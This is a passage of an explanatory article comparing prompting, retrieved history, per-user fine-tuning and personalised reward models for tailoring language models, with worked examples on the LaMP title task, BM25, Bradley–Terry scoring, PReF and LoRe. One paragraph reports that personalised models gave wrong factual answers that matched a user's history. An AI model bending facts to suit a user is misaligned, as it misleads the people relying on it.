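# Prompting, examples and retrieved history compared with trained reward models for personalising language models

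## What is being compared: prompts, examples, retrieved history and reward models

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Personalising such a model means making its answer depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. Developers usually tune a model on the pooled judgements of many people, so by default it gives everyone much the same answer. The two main ways to change this without retraining the model for each person are to put information about the user into the prompt, or to train a separate model, called a reward model, on the user's choices and use its scores to guide what the language model writes.

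*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as the dominant form of personalisation in commercial assistants and gives the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. Research on personal preferences, by contrast, has settled on collecting each user's choices, training a personal reward model on them, and assuming that a better reward model leads to better answers, according to *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Most of the direct evidence on whether this training is worth the effort comes from open models of up to about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model), and results at that size may not carry over to larger ones.

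### One abstract, several ways to title it

An imaginary researcher has written thirty papers on insects and needs a title for a new abstract, which reports that bees in city centres fly further to feed than bees in the countryside. Most of her earlier titles are short, plain questions. Writing such a title is a standard test of personalisation, one of seven in *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which uses real abstracts and their original titles. Her past abstracts and titles make up her user profile, the stored record from which a system can build prompts. The language model that writes the title is the generator.

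With zero-shot prompting, the generator receives the instruction and the abstract but no information about her. It might produce "Foraging distances of urban honeybees", a competent title but nothing like the ones she writes.

A written profile summary adds a sentence or two about the user to every prompt. A language model writes the summary in advance. For example, it might read a researcher's past papers and note that she likes short titles phrased as questions and avoids technical terms. Including the summary takes little compute, but the generator doesn't see anything the summary leaves out. Developers can also combine a summary with items from the user's history, as *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) does.

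In-context examples show the generator her work instead of a description. The prompt contains a handful of her old abstracts, each followed by its title, and then the new abstract with the title left blank. The generator continues the pattern without any change to its weights. If the system has records of her choices between titles, each example can include both the title she picked and the one she turned down. Rezk and colleagues used eight examples of this type in their main experiments. The simplest way to choose examples is at random. Retrieved examples come from a search of her history for papers that resemble the new abstract, so the generator sees her titles for other bee papers and not the one about moths.

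A personalised reward model is trained on her choices between pairs of titles, so the prompt needs no text about her. The model then gives any proposed title a score meant to track how much she would like it.

Per-user fine-tuning, the only method here that changes the generator, trains a small set of extra weights for it on one user's data alone. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) compared this method with both retrieved examples and profile summaries, for the hundred users with the longest histories in each test.

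### Text, vectors and weights

These methods differ most in where they keep the information about her. With prompting, all of it is text. She could read, correct or delete it, and a new paper becomes part of her profile as soon as the system saves it. However, the generator has to process the text again at each request, and the text can affect answers it should not. Sun and colleagues found that personalised models sometimes gave wrong answers that matched the user's history to factual questions that the same models answered correctly without it. In a simulation where small language models acted as users learning facts from a larger one, the learners were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher had access to a history. No people took part, so the size of that effect on human users is unknown.

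A personalised reward model typically stores its information about a user as a vector, a short list of numbers. For the title task, Rezk and colleagues used eight numbers per user in two such methods, PReF and LoRe. All users share the rest of the model, so a few choices from a new user can be enough to estimate her vector. However, people can't interpret the numbers by reading them, and developers must first train the shared part on many other people's choices. Some designs use a small neural network for each user instead of a vector.

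Per-user fine-tuning stores information about each user in model weights. Salemi and colleagues set this approach aside at the outset because a service with millions of users would have to store and run a separate set of weights for each one.

### How retrieval picks the examples

A profile may hold hundreds of items, too many to fit in a prompt or too expensive to process. Salemi and colleagues describe the selection as three steps. A query function turns the current request into a search query (for the title task, the query is the abstract). A retriever ranks the items in the user's profile and returns the best few. A prompt builder then joins the instruction, the abstract and the retrieved items into one text for the generator.

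The retriever can work by matching words. The usual formula is BM25, a ranking function that search engines have used for decades. For each word of the query, it adds to a past paper's score the quantity

rarity × count × (k + 1) / (count + k × L)

where "count" is how often the word appears in the past paper, "rarity" is larger for words that few papers contain, k is a constant often set near 1.2, and L is a correction for length that equals 1 for a paper of average length and is larger for longer ones. The word "bees" therefore counts for much more than "results". Repetition helps less and less: with k at 1.2 and average length, one mention multiplies the rarity by 1 and four mentions multiply it by about 1.7. Word order plays no role.

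BM25 fails when texts use different words for the same subject. An old abstract about "urban honeybees" may share almost no words with a query about "city bees". Embedding retrieval handles this case by using a neural network to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The network is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, and the retriever returns the papers whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Contriever is the most common embedding retriever in this literature. *LaMP* used it alongside BM25, random selection and a rule that takes the most recent items, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) still uses it to supply up to twenty records to a fixed nine-billion-parameter generator.

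Matching meaning more closely does not guarantee better titles. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* reports that Contriever added 10 to 30 seconds per request in its set-up without significantly outperforming BM25 on many of the *LaMP* tasks. This may be because both retrievers search by topic, while much of what the generator needs to learn is style. If every title our researcher wrote is a short question, five random titles will show that as well as the five closest matches. Retrieval helps more when her style varies with the subject or when she reuses particular terms.

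### The origin of prompting in place of training

The hope that examples could replace training comes largely from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. At 77.7% of positions, a tuned Llama-2 model chose the token that its base version also ranked first, and the differences were mostly in style, such as opening phrases and disclaimers. So Lin and colleagues left the weights alone and wrote a fixed prompt of about a thousand tokens, with a general description of a good assistant and three carefully styled examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to the team's own set of 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its officially tuned version, while the weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, against 4.47 for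 its tuned version. Examples retrieved by embedding from a pool of 800,000 did worse than the three fixed ones (3.72 on Llama-2-7B). But the pool was general and nobody had restyled its answers, so this result is better evidence about the value of style than about searching one person's history.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) then repeated the test on MT-Bench, an established benchmark of two-turn conversations with scores up to 10. The prompted models usually scored lower than their tuned versions, and the gap did not close with size. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with the prompt and 8.00 when tuned, while GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt and 8.99 when tuned. The prompted models did especially badly on second turns. Adding good examples helped only up to about thirty. Some of the original success also had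 little to do with the examples, since a later version of Mistral-7B, using the same decoding settings, scored 6.61 on first turns without examples and 7.00 with them.

The most relevant part of their study for personalisation compares prompting and fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples. On the first turn, Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt than when fine-tuned on the same number, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompting result. On the second turn, fine-tuning consistently did better. These results are only suggestive for personalisation because they concern a general assistant's manner, not one person's taste. Still, a user with a few dozen past choices is in the range where prompting did well, at least for a single request such as a title.

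### From choices to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Since people find it hard to put consistent numbers on texts, the training data usually consist of preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the user preferred. The Bradley–Terry model connects the pairs to the numbers. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

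P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A is "Do city bees travel further for food?", B is the zero-shot title, "Foraging distances of urban honeybees", and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that she picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice. It is 0.37 if she picked A and 1.17 if she picked B, which had only a 31% chance. If she picked B, training adjusts the reward model to narrow the gap between the two scores or reverse it.

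This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both does not change the probability, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The spread of the rewards can also vary between trained reward models, and Rezk and colleagues had to tune the weight on the reward separately for each one they used to guide generation.

A global reward model, trained on all users' choices together, gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it. Methods like PReF and LoRe personalise the score by describing each answer with a list of features and each user with a vector of the same length. The reward is the inner product of the two, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

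r(user, answer) = u₁ × f₁ + u₂ × f₂ + …

Suppose there are two features, the first measuring how far a title is a plain question and the second how technical it is. Title A has the features (1, 0) and title B has (0, 1). If our researcher's vector is (1.2, 0.4), the rewards are the 1.2 and 0.4 used above. For a colleague with the vector (0.3, 1.3), the rewards are 0.3 for A and 1.3 for B, and the same formula gives a 27% chance that the colleague picks A. Only the vector differs between the two people, since the titles' features stay the same. Real features don't have names like these. Training finds the features that best account for the choices of many users, and some may not correspond to anything a person could describe.

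### Turning a score into text

A reward model scores text but does not generate it. A developer could in principle use the scores to retrain the generator for each user by reinforcement learning, but Rezk and colleagues regard this as computationally infeasible for large numbers of users, so most of the research applies the scores during or after generation.

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward model while the answer is being generated. In *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), the generator produces a shortlist of likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added. The system then picks the token with the highest weighted sum of the generator's score and the reward score. If the reward score has a weight of zero, this is ordinary decoding. One difficulty is that the reward model was trained on complete answers but here has to score fragments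 such as "Do city".

In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N different titles in full, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Because the titles are complete, the scorer judges the type of text it was built for, but it can only choose among the titles the generator wrote. The generator must also run N times for one answer, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*.

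### What the scores measure

The most common test of a reward model is reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Rezk and colleagues added policy accuracy, which is the same share computed with the full scoring rule used during generation. The two measures can give different results for the same pair. Suppose the reward model scores the user's preferred title 0.8 higher than the other title, and the reward has a weight of 0.5, giving the preferred title a lead of 0.4. If the generator's log-probability is 1.0 higher for the other title, the combined rule ranks the pair wrongly even though the reward model ranks it correctly. Policy accuracy can also be measured for prompting, where there is no reward, by putting the user's examples in the prompt and checking which title the generator then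 gives the higher probability per token. Both measures test only how a system ranks existing titles, so a system could do well on them and still write poor titles.

Researchers often judge generated text by comparing it with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share. If the researcher's own title was "Do city bees travel further for food?" (seven words) and a system produces "How far do city bees fly for food?" (eight words), the titles share five words, which are "do", "city", "bees", "for" and "food". Precision is the shared fraction of the system's title, 5/8 or 0.63, and recall is the shared fraction of hers, 5/7 or 0.71. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both titles, 10/15 or 0.67. Some papers multiply the score by 100, which gives 67 here. On that scale,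 if both titles are ten words long, each additional shared word adds ten points, so an average gain of three points means roughly one more matching word in every three titles.

The measure is crude. "Foraging distances of urban honeybees" scores zero against her title although it covers the same subject, and her own title with the words in reverse order scores a perfect 1. ROUGE-L, which counts the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both texts (gaps allowed), lowers the reversed title's score to 0.14, but it handles paraphrases no better. Both measures have the advantage that the user, not another model, supplies the standard of comparison. However, they assume that the title she wrote is the one she would most like to receive. That seems close enough to true for a scholar titling her own paper, but it would be hard to justify for someone asking a chatbot for advice, who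 has no finished answer in mind.

An LLM judge covers such cases. Researchers prompt a language model to decide which of two answers is better, and it can credit a good paraphrase or compare answers for which no reference exists. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-based judgements agreed with human comparisons 87.8% of the time, but warned that judges asked only for an overall verdict may favour longer and more polite answers. Those human comparisons reflected annotators' views of general quality. To judge on our researcher's behalf, the model needs her examples in its prompt, and it then becomes another predictor of her taste, with its own errors. Rezk and colleagues add that such a judge only ranks methods against each other, so it may correctly pick the better of two titles when she would have rejected both.

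## Retrieved history against per-user fine-tuning: the LaMP benchmark

Much of the evidence on retrieved history comes from LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues assembled from things real people had written or chosen. In three of its seven tasks, the language model picks a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a viewer gave a film, or how many stars a shopper gave with a review. In the other four, it writes a short text: the headline of a journalist's article, the title of a scholar's paper, the subject line of an office worker's email, or a version, in the user's own words, of a tweet that ChatGPT has paraphrased. A user's history consists of past items of the same kind, usually with the user's label or text attached. The average history length varies by task, from fewer than 20 tweets to more than 200 news articles.

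The benchmark has two versions. The first tests on users whose data was not used in training, and each user's history contains all their other items, regardless of date. The second tests on later items from users whose data was used in training, and the history contains only older items.

Adding retrieved items to the prompt raised scores by an average of 12.2% without changing the generator's weights. Salemi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model (250 million parameters) to do each task with retrieved items. With this model, the average gain was 23.5%. They pooled many users' data for the fine-tuning, so it mainly taught the model how to use a history.

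The results behind these averages vary widely by task. With FlanT5-XXL, an open model of 11 billion parameters, retrieval raised accuracy on new users' citations from 52.0% to 69.9%, where guessing gives 50%. ROUGE-1 rose from 36.2 to 48.2 for email subjects (all ROUGE scores in this section are multiplied by 100), but it rose only 0.8 points for titles and fell half a point for tweets.

### The scholarly-title task, step by step

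The title task is LaMP-5, the fifth in the benchmark. Salemi and colleagues start from a public database of scientific papers, keep those in English that have an abstract, and group them by author. They drop authors with fewer than fifty papers. For each remaining author, they pick one paper at random and use its abstract as the request and its title as the reference text. The author's other papers, about ninety on average, form the profile. In the version for known users, the test paper is more recent than every paper in the profile.

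At test time, the prompt builder turns each retrieved paper into a line with its title in quotation marks, then "is the title for", then its abstract. It joins these lines with "and", adds "Following the given patterns", and ends with the request to write a title for the new abstract.

The prompt has room for 512 tokens. The system reserves 256 of them for the request and divides the rest equally among the retrieved papers, so with four papers each gets (512 − 256) / 4 = 64 tokens. When a paper doesn't fit, the system shortens its abstract and keeps its full title.

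On new users, FlanT5-XXL scored 44.2 without history and 45.0 with it. Titles here average about nine words, so the gain is roughly one more matching word in every fourteen titles. GPT-3.5 gained even less, from 38.7 to 39.0. The small fine-tuned model gained more, from 41.8 to 45.0. An abstract probably determines most of the words in its title, which would leave little for a history to add. Rezk and colleagues later built Pref-LaMP, their direct comparison of prompting and reward models, on this task.

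### Retrieval against an adapter for each user

Salemi and colleagues had set per-user fine-tuning aside as too expensive, but two of them later tested it. In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) ran both methods with FlanT5-XXL on all seven tasks in the version of LaMP for known users. They kept each user's data from influencing any other user's model.

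Their fine-tuning method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A user's set of these small matrices is called an adapter. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, at ranks from 8 to 64, with fifty passes over each user's history. For titles, each past abstract was an input and its title was the desired output. For retrieval, they put four past items in the prompt.

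Averaged over the tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, fine-tuning per-user adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Adding the adapters to retrieval therefore increased the improvement by about one percentage point.

The size of the gap depends partly on the retriever. The best results came from RSPG, a method from *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) that chooses a suitable retriever for each request. In Salemi and Zamani's per-task results, the gains average about 15% for RSPG and about 8% for BM25 alone, which matches words. BM25 still did far better than the adapters, but nearly half of the 15% gain depends on a more elaborate system than most people have in mind when they say retrieval takes few resources.

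The design also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage on two tasks. Histories for the citation task contain papers but no record of choices between candidates, so the adapters learned to write an abstract from a title rather than to pick which paper someone will cite. Accuracy stayed at chance (50.6% at best, against 67.2% with RSPG). For the tweet task, the adapters learned to complete tweets but were tested on paraphrasing them. However, fine-tuning did no better on titles, where the training and test tasks matched exactly.

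No method changed the title scores much. The unpersonalised model scored 47.8, the adapters 47.7 or 47.8, BM25 47.7, Contriever 48.3 and the combination at most 48.1. The original LaMP paper reports 47.1 for the same unpersonalised model on the same version of the task. That 0.7-point difference between baselines is larger than any of these gains, so it would be unwise to rank the methods by half a point.

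### How the amount of history matters

Salemi and Zamani suspected that the adapters had too little data to learn from. To check, they marked each user as a success or a failure depending on whether personalisation had improved the score, left out users whose score did not change, and correlated this outcome with the number of items in the user's history. The correlation for fine-tuning was positive overall and on five of the seven tasks. The correlation for retrieval was negative overall, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the right items in a longer history. They conclude that retrieval suits people with little history and that fine-tuning does better as the history grows.

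This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. People with long histories differ from people with short ones in other ways, and the analysis counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. A better test would give the system 10, 50 and then 200 items from the same users.

Titles were an exception, with a zero or negative correlation. Salemi and Zamani examined 18 cases where performance dropped, and in 17 of them the user was not the main author of most papers in the profile. Authors with very long publication lists are often senior researchers whose colleagues do the writing. The "user" in this task is therefore sometimes a research group, and training the adapter on the whole profile may teach it several people's habits.

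The case for adapters is therefore strongest for users with a lot of data. An adapter can learn from an entire history, while a prompt with four retrieved items leaves out the rest. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* proposes OPPU, which gives each user a separate adapter on top of Llama-2-7B. The tests cover only heavy users, and the base model first trains on other users' data, so the adapter only has to learn how one user differs from the others. Salemi and Zamani gave their adapters neither advantage. OPPU's results are a reasonable guide to what a service could do for its heaviest users, but not for new ones.

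A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, could in principle also help a new user. It would take the user's history as input and produce an adapter in one pass, without training on that user. The developers would still have to train it on many other users' data, as they do for the shared part of a personalised reward model.

### Is the gain personal?

A retrieved example shows the generator a person's taste, but it also shows what a title looks like in this dataset, how long it usually is, and which terms belong to the subject. Someone else's paper could supply that general information. To measure the effect of the person's own history, an experimenter has to swap in someone else's and see how much of the gain remains.

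The original LaMP results already include a simple version of this control. Salemi and colleagues gave their small fine-tuned model either no history, one random item from the pool of all users, one random item of the user's own, or the user's own item that best matched the request. These are the results for new users:

| Task and measure | No history | Random item, any user | Random item, own | Best match, own (BM25) | Best match, own (Contriever) |
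|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy (%) | 51.8 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Film tags, accuracy (%) | 46.8 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| Star ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 37.9 | 47.3 | 48.6 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
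| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

For citations and film tags, a random item from the user's own history beat one from the general pool by more than five percentage points, so the history gives the model information about the user. For email subjects, a random email from anyone raised the score by 9.4 points, so nearly half of the total gain on that task did not depend on who the user was. Using a random email of the user's own instead added only 1.3 points more.

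The further ten points gained by using the best-matching email may not reflect taste either. Emails in one thread tend to share a subject line, and in this version of the benchmark the history can include later messages from the same thread. When Salemi and colleagues allowed only older emails, BM25's advantage over a random email from the same user shrank from 10 points to 1.2. Repeated subject lines would explain the drop, although the paper doesn't test this.

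For scholarly titles, adding one random paper by the author scored about the same as adding one by anybody (40.9 against 40.8), and both scored lower than adding none. Only a paper on a similar subject helped. The version for known users shows the same pattern, with 46.2 for no history, 45.9 for a random paper by anybody, 46.0 for a random one by the author and 47.1 for the author's best match. If authors had a strong personal style of title, a random example should have revealed some of it. A single example can show only so much, but these figures suggest that retrieval mostly supplies vocabulary here.

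That leaves open whether a similar paper by someone else would do just as well. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*. They used the same small model on six of the tasks and compared random and best-matching items from the user with random and best-matching items from other people. Other people's best-matching items improved titles and film tags but made results on the other four tasks worse than using no history. On most tasks they also did worse than random items from the user. The user's own best-matching items did best in almost every case, and Wu and colleagues report that the conclusions also held for Llama-2 without fine-tuning.

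Wu and colleagues conclude that personal information matters more than similarity. This seems right for most of the benchmark, but the control is not clean for titles. To keep the comparison fair, they searched a random sample of other people's items no larger than an average user's history. For titles, that means about ninety papers from all over science. The closest match to an abstract about city bees might be a paper on crop yields, while our researcher's own history is full of papers on insects. Her papers would be more useful even if she had no distinctive style. Searching every other bee researcher's papers would be a harder and more informative test.

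Personalisation may also make less difference to short texts with a known format. On questions that need long answers, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) reports improvements of up to 39% from adding personal context, though this figure doesn't separate the effect of personal information from that of other useful context.

### Which part of the history does the work

In the version of LaMP for known users, taking the most recent item from a user's history worked about as well as searching for a similar one. Recency scored 54.9% on film tags, against 53.9% for BM25 and 53.3% for Contriever, and 46.6 on titles, against 47.1 and 47.2. A service without a search index could therefore start with the most recent item and lose little performance.

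Wu and colleagues also varied the two parts of each example separately. Each past item has an input (an abstract) and an output (its title), and they selected the two by different methods, so many abstracts appeared beside the wrong titles. This mismatch mostly did no harm. When both parts came from random papers by the author, the generated titles scored 42.1 on ROUGE-L. The score rose to 44.5 when the abstracts stayed random but the titles came from the author's most similar papers, while choosing the abstracts by similarity made little difference.

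Examples without their inputs worked as well as complete ones for headlines, and better for film tags and titles. Leaving out the inputs also saves space, which Wu and colleagues used to show the model more past outputs. The exception was star ratings, since a bare "4" means nothing without the review it belongs to. These results suggest filling our researcher's prompt with old titles and dropping the abstracts, with the most relevant titles first because items near the start had more influence.

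### Training the choice of examples

BM25 and Contriever choose items that resemble the request, but these are not always the items that help. Two nearly identical papers on city bees, for example, may give the generator no more useful information than one of them. In *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) train a small network, PURPLE, to choose items that help. The generator stays frozen and there are no per-user weights, so PURPLE falls between plain retrieval and the trained methods.

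Contriever first narrows the history to 20 candidates. PURPLE then scores each candidate between 0 and 1, based on the request and what the other candidates offer. During training, it draws ordered lists of five at random, one item at a time. The chance of picking an item is its score divided by the total score of the items not yet picked, so higher-scoring items are more likely to come early. The probability of a list is the product of these chances. With three candidates scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6/1.0 × 0.3/0.4, or 45%. The chance of drawing them in the reverse order is 0.3/1.0 × 0.6/0.7, or about 26%.

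There are about 1.9 million ways to pick an ordered list of five items from 20, too many to try, so PURPLE samples 32 lists for each training request. It puts each list in the prompt and measures the log-probability that the generator assigns to the text the user actually wrote. Training makes PURPLE more likely to pick the lists that gave that text a higher log-probability than the others did. After training, it uses the five items with the highest scores.

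The training signal is thus the user's own text, with no preference pairs or separate reward model. Log-probability also captures small improvements that a score on the final output would miss, since two lists can lead the generator to write the same title even when one makes the real title more likely. PURPLE did worse on all six LaMP tasks when Yuan and colleagues used ROUGE or accuracy as the reward instead.

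PURPLE improves on Contriever on some tasks, but the gains are generally small. With Llama-3-8B, film tags improved from 47.2% to 49.6%, headlines from 17.2 to 17.6 and titles from 41.1 to 41.4. REPLUG, an older method that runs the generator separately for each retrieved item and blends the predictions, did better on titles, at 42.5. Keeping plain Contriever but replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with the 70-billion version raised titles to 44.1, about ten times the gain from PURPLE. With the larger generator, PURPLE's advantage on film tags fell from 2.4 points to 0.4. Yuan and colleagues do not report scores without history in these comparisons, so the results show which selection method is better but not how much the history contributes.

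They also asked people to compare 250 pairs of tweets, one written using records selected by PURPLE and the other using records selected by ICR, which ranks them with a language model. The evaluators chose PURPLE's tweet as the better match for the user's persona 57.2% of the time. With 250 comparisons the margin of error is about six points, so the preference is probably real but could be slight. The evaluators were strangers who had read a snippet of the user's history, and the users might have chosen differently.

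PURPLE did slightly worse on tweets with 10 or 15 records in the prompt than with five. *Less Is Personal*, from September 2026, trains a system to find the smallest set of records sufficient for the task. It compares this system with eight retrieval-based methods on six LaMP tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B as the main generator and Llama-3.1-8B as a second one. Both are newer than the FlanT5 models behind most of the results above, but they still have only eight or nine billion parameters. A much larger generator may be better at ignoring records that don't help, which would make careful selection matter less.

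## Learning a reward for each user from a few choices: PReF and LoRe

Retrieval needs a history of the user's past writing, which many people who use an assistant don't have, but anyone can choose between two answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say that training a separate reward model for one person typically takes thousands of these choices. Their method, PReF, aims to need only ten to twenty. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on users with about four choices each.

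PReF and LoRe both use reward factorisation, introduced earlier, in which the reward is the inner product of an answer's features and a user's weights. K is the number of features, which some papers call base rewards.

### Why a few choices can be enough

Users' rewards for different answers can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each answer. For 1,000 users and 10,000 answers, the table has 10 million cells. Recommender systems have long relied on the assumption that such a table has low rank, meaning that K numbers per user and K numbers per answer are enough to reconstruct every cell. With K at 8, the table reduces to 8 × (1,000 + 10,000) = 88,000 numbers, and a new user adds only eight unknowns. Because a language model can write an unlimited number of answers, PReF and LoRe use a network to compute each answer's numbers from the text instead of storing them.

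This only works if people differ in a few main ways and those differences already appear among the training users. Suppose our researcher loves alliteration in titles and none of the training users cared about it. The network will probably have no feature for alliteration, in which case the system can't learn this preference however many choices she makes. In-context examples don't have this limit in principle, because the generator can copy any pattern it detects in them.

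### Fitting the weights to three choices

Suppose K = 2, with the same two features as in the earlier example. The first now measures how question-like a title is, and the second measures how technical it is. Our researcher has made three choices. For each one, the system subtracts the rejected title's features from the picked title's features.

| Title she picked | Title she rejected | Difference (question, technical) |
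|---|---|---|
| Do city bees travel further for food? | Foraging distances of urban honeybees | (1, −1) |
| Do moths avoid street lights? | Moths avoid street lights | (1, 0) |
| Why do beetle larvae enter diapause? | Why do young beetles stop growing? | (0, 1) |

The features stay fixed, so finding her weights is an ordinary logistic regression. In PReF's version, the system looks for the weights u = (u₁, u₂) that minimise

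Σ ln(1 + exp(−u·d)) + (β/2) × (u₁² + u₂²)

where d is the difference for each pair and the sum runs over the three pairs. The first part is the Bradley–Terry penalty for predicting her choices badly. The second part discourages large weights, and β sets how strongly.

Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each title in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. Each pair pulls the weights in the direction of its difference, by an amount equal to the probability that the model gives to the title she rejected. The total pull at the start is 0.5 × [(1, −1) + (1, 0) + (0, 1)] = (1, 0), so the weight on questions grows, while the bee and beetle pairs cancel out on technicality. As the weight on questions grows, the model predicts the bee choice better and that pair pulls less. The beetle pair then pulls harder on technicality than the bee pair, and that weight turns slightly positive. With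 β = 1, the weights settle at about (0.69, 0.11).

These weights give a 64% chance that she picks the bee question, 67% for the moth question and 53% for the technical beetle title. All three predictions are correctly above 50%, though the last is only slightly above.

The penalty in the second part of the formula matters a great deal with so few choices. Weights of (2, 1) also rank all three pairs correctly, and larger multiples of them fit the choices even better, so the weights would grow indefinitely without the penalty. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 gives weights of about (2.5, 1.0) and raises the chance that she picks the bee question from 64% to 82%. Both fits rank the bee titles in the same order, so they would get the same reward accuracy on that pair. However, the gap between the two titles' rewards is 0.58 with β = 1 and 1.54 with β = 0.1, which matters when a system adds the reward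 to the generator's own score while writing.

### How PReF learns the features and picks its questions

Fitting a new user's weights is easy because the features already exist. Learning the features and the training users' weights together is much harder, since each depends on the other. For instance, doubling all the features and halving all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave unstable results.

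PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of a table of choices. The table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, with a 1 where the user picked the first answer and a 0 where they picked the second. The SVD breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. Each pattern gives every user a score and every pair a score, and multiplying the two gives the pattern's contribution to a cell. PReF keeps the K strongest patterns and uses their scores as first guesses for the users' weights and the pairs' feature differences. Ordinary training then refines both, with a penalty on large user weights to control the scale. Without the SVD, performance varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

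This starting point works best when many users have judged the same pairs. If only one person has judged each pair, the table has one entry per column and contains almost no information about which users agree with each other.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. It looks for the pair on which the remaining uncertainty about her weights has the greatest effect on the prediction. For a pair with feature difference d, the uncertainty is proportional to

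√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over her earlier choices, and p is the probability the model gives to the title she picked. H measures how thoroughly her choices have tested each direction. After the three choices above (with β = 1), a second question like the bee pair, with a difference of (1, −1), scores 1.09. A pair in which one title is both more of a question and more technical, with a difference of (1, 1), scores 1.27, so PReF would choose that difference instead and generate two answers that differ in roughly that way. In one test, 15 questions chosen like this worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

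### How LoRe, PAL and VPL represent a user

LoRe is simpler than PReF. In the published experiments, it uses the 4,096 numbers that an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model computes for each answer just before its final score. The only shared part LoRe trains is a linear map from these numbers to K base rewards, which has about 33,000 parameters when K is 8. Each user's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. Because LoRe doesn't use an SVD, it doesn't need several people to judge the same answers.

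The restriction on the weights can change the result. LoRe would put a weight of 1 on questions and 0 on technicality if it were fitted to our researcher's three choices with the same two features. Any weight on technicality has to come out of the weight on questions, and the bee and moth choices together count for more than the beetle choice. LoRe also can't give a feature a negative weight, so to represent people who dislike technical titles, it has to learn a base reward that favours plain ones.

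*PAL* (Chen and Rege, 2024) builds on the ideal point model, in which each person has an imaginary perfect answer and prefers whichever real answer is closer to it. PAL learns a small set of prototype points shared by everyone and represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. A new user therefore needs only a few weights, as in LoRe. In another version of PAL, the ideal point moves with the prompt, so a person can want short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. Bose and colleagues point out that this second version is a special case of their own formula.

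VPL, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), adapts to a new user without fitting any weights. A trained network called an encoder summarises the user's past choices as a vector, which the reward model takes as input alongside the answer. During training, VPL adds noise to the vector so that the reward model also learns sensible scores for users who fall between the ones it has seen. Adapting to a new user is very fast because no weights are fitted, but the result depends on how well the encoder summarises their choices. Both Shenfeld and colleagues and Bose and colleagues found that VPL gained little from additional choices.

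### The authors' own tests of PReF

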